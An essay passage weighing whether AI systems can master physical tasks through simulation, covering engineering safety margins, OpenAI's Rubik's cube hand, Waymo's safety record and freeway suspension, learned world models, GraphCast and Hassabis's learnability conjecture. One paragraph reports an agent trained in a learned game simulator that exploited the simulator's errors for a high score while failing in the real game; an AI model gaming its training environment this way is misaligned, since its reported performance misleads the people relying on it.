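A reader commenting under Lee's first article had already raised a difficulty with his argument. Engineers calculate, build a skyscraper once and usually get it right, even when the design is new, instead of putting up several and learning from the collapses. The reader also asked why simulation could reduce the number of tests to one but never to zero.

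Part of the answer is that the data was collected earlier. Engineers know how strong steel is because laboratories have broken many samples of it. Lee can count this as real-world data, so it doesn't refute him, but it weakens his further claim that an AI would have to gather data by the same slow methods as everyone else, because much of the data it needs may already exist.

Safety margins are the rest of the answer. Suppose a beam has to hold 10 tonnes, and the engineer's model overestimates its strength by 30 per cent. If the engineer designs for twice the load, the model predicts a strength of 20 tonnes and the real beam holds about 15.4, so the building stands. Rockets can't carry that much extra weight, so their engineers use smaller margins. With a margin of 25 per cent and the same error in the model, a part predicted to hold 12.5 tonnes holds only about 9.6, and it breaks under the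 10-tonne load.

The history of rockets fits this. SpaceX's first three Falcon 1 launches failed, in 2006, 2007 and 2008, because of a corroded nut, sloshing fuel, and leftover thrust that pushed one stage into the next after they separated. But NASA put two astronauts on the space shuttle's first orbital flight in 1981, without an uncrewed test, and they came home safely. During re-entry a flap at the back of the shuttle had to tilt about twice as far as predicted, because wind tunnels hadn't reproduced how very hot air behaves. The flap could move far enough, so the mistake did no harm.

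A design can work the first time if the simulator's errors are smaller than the design's margins. Engineers can be confident of this only when they have measured something similar before, so there is no sharp line between needing one test and needing none.

### A hand that practised for 13,000 years

OpenAI's robot hand, which Lee mentioned, shows how this works for a learner. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered hand whose controller learned entirely from about 13,000 years of simulated experience. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the controller learned how to turn them without dropping the cube.

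The researchers first had to correct their simulator. They sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, and the joints moved in visibly different ways. In the real hand, for example, the lower part of a finger bends before the tip. They added virtual tendons and pulleys, then adjusted the settings until the two hands moved alike. This supports Lee, because the simulator was good enough only after it had been fitted to real measurements.

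Their other method supports King. They trained the controller in a huge variety of slightly wrong simulators instead of trying to make one perfect one. A procedure called automatic domain randomisation starts with a single setting, then widens the range of properties such as friction and cube size whenever the controller performs well. If the range becomes wide enough, the real hand is just one more variation. The controller also had a memory, and the researchers found signs that it used its first few moves to work out what kind of hand it was controlling.

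They measured the effect on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another until it drops the block or reaches 50 targets. The table gives the average number reached over 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| How the researchers varied the simulator | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, for the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
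| Automatically, with much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen the first controller, although it was far worse than the second on the real hand. Ten trials is a small sample, but the gap is large.

The network that tracked the block and cube through cameras had a more extreme version of the same problem. After training on images without random variation, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. A random guess would be off by about 126 degrees on average. With random variation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

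The skills carried over to the physical cube, but not reliably. OpenAI reported that the hand solved it in 60 per cent of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, and in 20 per cent when it took 26. The cube used in these attempts had sensors inside that measured the angles of its faces.

The drone Swift is a better example for King. In August 2023, a few months before the exchange, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that it had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift learned to fly in simulation, and the researchers used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Lee wrote that he didn't see how practice in a simulator could lead to superhuman performance at physical tasks, but it had already done so in drone racing. He was right that real data would be needed, though, and a drone race, with its marked course and clock, is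 about as close to a game as a physical task can be.

### Waymo's virtual and real miles

Driving is much less like a game, which is why Lee used Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, as his main example. He cited the company's 2021 figures of 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in its simulator, which he estimated was about 25,000 lifetimes of driving for a typical American. Yet in 2023 he found the cars still worse than people in some ways. They had trouble with unusual traffic and with following directions from police officers and firefighters, and they didn't carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver.

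His doubts about superhuman driving now look too strong, at least for city streets. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Those are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study had similar results. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities from 2021 to 2024. Austin was the exception, where Waymo's rate was higher. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive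 only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo's freeway driving has gone much as Lee would have expected. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and started again in July. In early November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called driverless Waymo cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways starting 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

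Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas. The rest of the service is still large, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

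These failures involve road workers and police, the kind of people Lee said were hard to simulate. They fit his argument about unknown failures less well, because Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones since at least May and had tried without success to fix it.

Waymo's success doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because the company was also collecting more real data. Simulation is still useful because serious crashes are too rare to train a driver on, and collecting more examples would mean more people getting hurt. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies that its cars had only about three.

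### Simulators that learn

Engineers wrote most of the rules in the robot hand's simulator. A learned simulator, often called a world model, learns its rules from recordings. MuZero's model was one of these, but it only had to predict what mattered for the score. Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns to predict what the agent will see. One network compresses each image into a short code. Another takes the code and an action, and predicts the next code and the reward. The agent then practises inside these predictions, typically for about 15 steps at a time, before starting again from a situation that really occurred.

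The short practice runs limit the damage from errors. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 15-step run has an 86 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, compared with 37 per cent for a 100-step run.

Learning the simulator can also reduce the need for real data. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues, including Hafner, put Dreamer on a four-legged robot that started on its back. Without a hand-written simulator, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. This doesn't fit well with Lee's picture of slow, laborious data collection, although learning from mistakes is much more expensive when they involve crashing cars.

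A learner can also exploit its simulator's mistakes. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated this in 2018 with a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player tries to survive for up to 2,100 steps. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from throwing anything, and it survived for an average of 2,086 steps. In the real game, it averaged 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the copy's predictions more random, the mistakes became harder to exploit. The agent's average fell to 918 in the copy but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

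A high score in a learned simulator may only mean that the agent has exploited an error in the simulator. Better learners are also better at finding such errors, which makes this a particular problem for the method reading. AlphaZero never had this problem because its simulator used the exact rules of the game.

Later models simulate much richer worlds. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned the building game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without playing it during training. It then obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of actions, though in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. The same year, Google DeepMind released Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. DeepMind said Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes, offered a limited range of actions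 and had trouble with several independent characters in one scene, which is again Lee's difficulty with people.

In 2023, one of Lee's readers suggested that a language model could act as a "game master", inventing situations for another AI to practise in. DeepMind tried something close to this with SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional games that it announced in November 2025. A language model set the tasks and scored the attempts, and some of the practice took place in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 improved at these tasks without further human demonstrations. The reader also saw a weakness in the idea, that a model trained on a lot of fiction may treat it as fact. SIMA 2's results are from virtual worlds, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to the physical world.

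In February 2026, Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving. Its simulator generates camera images and matching readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It can start from a real event, such as a car coming the wrong way, and generate a different continuation (Waymo, 2026). The simulator is meant to let Waymo's driving system practise situations that its cars have never met. Genie 3 learned about the world from a very large and varied collection of videos, according to Waymo, quoted in The Decoder.

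This partly answers Lee's argument about unknown failures. A simulator trained on other people's videos may produce events that Waymo's engineers never thought of, such as an animal on the road. But someone still has to ask for the event or generate enough scenes for it to turn up by chance. The simulator also has to show correctly how the event would unfold. The freeway incidents came nine months after Waymo's announcement, so generating rare scenes doesn't guarantee that the cars will handle them.

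The clearest test on physical robots came from Meta in 2025. Its model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Researchers give the model a picture of the desired result. The model predicts the results of several sequences of movements, and the arm makes the first movement of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The process then repeats with a new view of the scene. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

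This is very close to what King proposed. A network learned from physical data, and a search through its predictions chose the moves. The tasks were short, though, and a person had to supply the goal.

### Predicting without understanding the law

Weather forecasting offers more support for King's idea of a network that learns to predict physics. In November 2023, the month of his comment, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of weather records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The conventional system uses the equations of physics to calculate how air moves, while GraphCast learned a shortcut. In his follow-up comment, King had said a network could find such a shortcut.

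But a network can predict well without having learned the law behind its predictions. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planets orbiting stars until it could forecast their paths very accurately. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force with one short formula, but the network's answers fitted formulas that had little to do with Newton's and differed for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned many local rules of thumb instead of the general law.

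This matters for King's jump from physics to people, because a network that relies on rules of thumb needs examples of each kind of situation, and collider data contains no examples of diplomacy. A network that had learned the general law might apply it to something new.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has offered a reason to expect such shortcuts to be common. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and in his Nobel lecture that December he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

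He reasons from the successes of AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, and AlphaGo played it brilliantly after looking at a tiny fraction of them. In 1969, the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could fold into perhaps $10^{300}$ shapes. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take $10^{288}$ seconds, yet real proteins often fold in milliseconds. Something must guide them toward the right shape, and AlphaFold learned enough about it to predict the shape directly.

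Hassabis thinks this is typical of nature. Proteins that fold reliably survive evolution, and stable mountains and orbits survive slower processes such as erosion. Whatever survives has structure that a network can learn and use to search efficiently. He contrasts this with breaking a large number into its prime factors, where there may be no pattern to learn.

The examples don't quite support the same conclusion. AlphaGo's successors could generate as many games as they needed from the rules of Go, whereas AlphaFold learned mainly from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. A reader of Lee's reply had listed AlphaFold among the systems that real-world data made possible. A pattern that would be easy to learn from data may still be impossible to learn because nobody has collected the data, as in Lee's example of an invasion of Taiwan.

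The argument from evolution also covers fewer cases than the conjecture. In 1998, computer scientists proved that finding the best fold in a simplified model of proteins is intractable in general, if a widely believed assumption about hard problems is true. Natural proteins avoid this problem because evolution discarded the ones that couldn't fold. So AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no single stable shape for it to find.

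Cryptography provides a more general reason for doubt. In 1984, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build functions with a short secret key whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random numbers, provided that some well-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A 128-bit key fits on one line of a page, but there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys. A rule can therefore be short and easy to apply but practically impossible to learn from its outputs, which also counts against King's suggestion that the world is learnable because its rules are simple.

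Quantum physics raises a similar doubt. Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it on an ordinary computer. If there isn't one, a large quantum computer would be a physical object whose behaviour no ordinary computer could efficiently predict.

Hassabis could reply that encrypted messages and quantum computers are artificial, and that he is talking about nature. That would protect the conjecture but make it less useful to a player in a world full of people and their machines. He could also say that anything no algorithm can learn isn't really a pattern, but then nothing could count against the conjecture.

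Encryption prevents prediction because people designed it to. Generals and poker players also try to be unpredictable, but they are much less effective than ciphers, and poker programs have beaten professionals. So the conjecture is most plausible for proteins, weather and moving objects, and least plausible where someone gains by being unpredictable.
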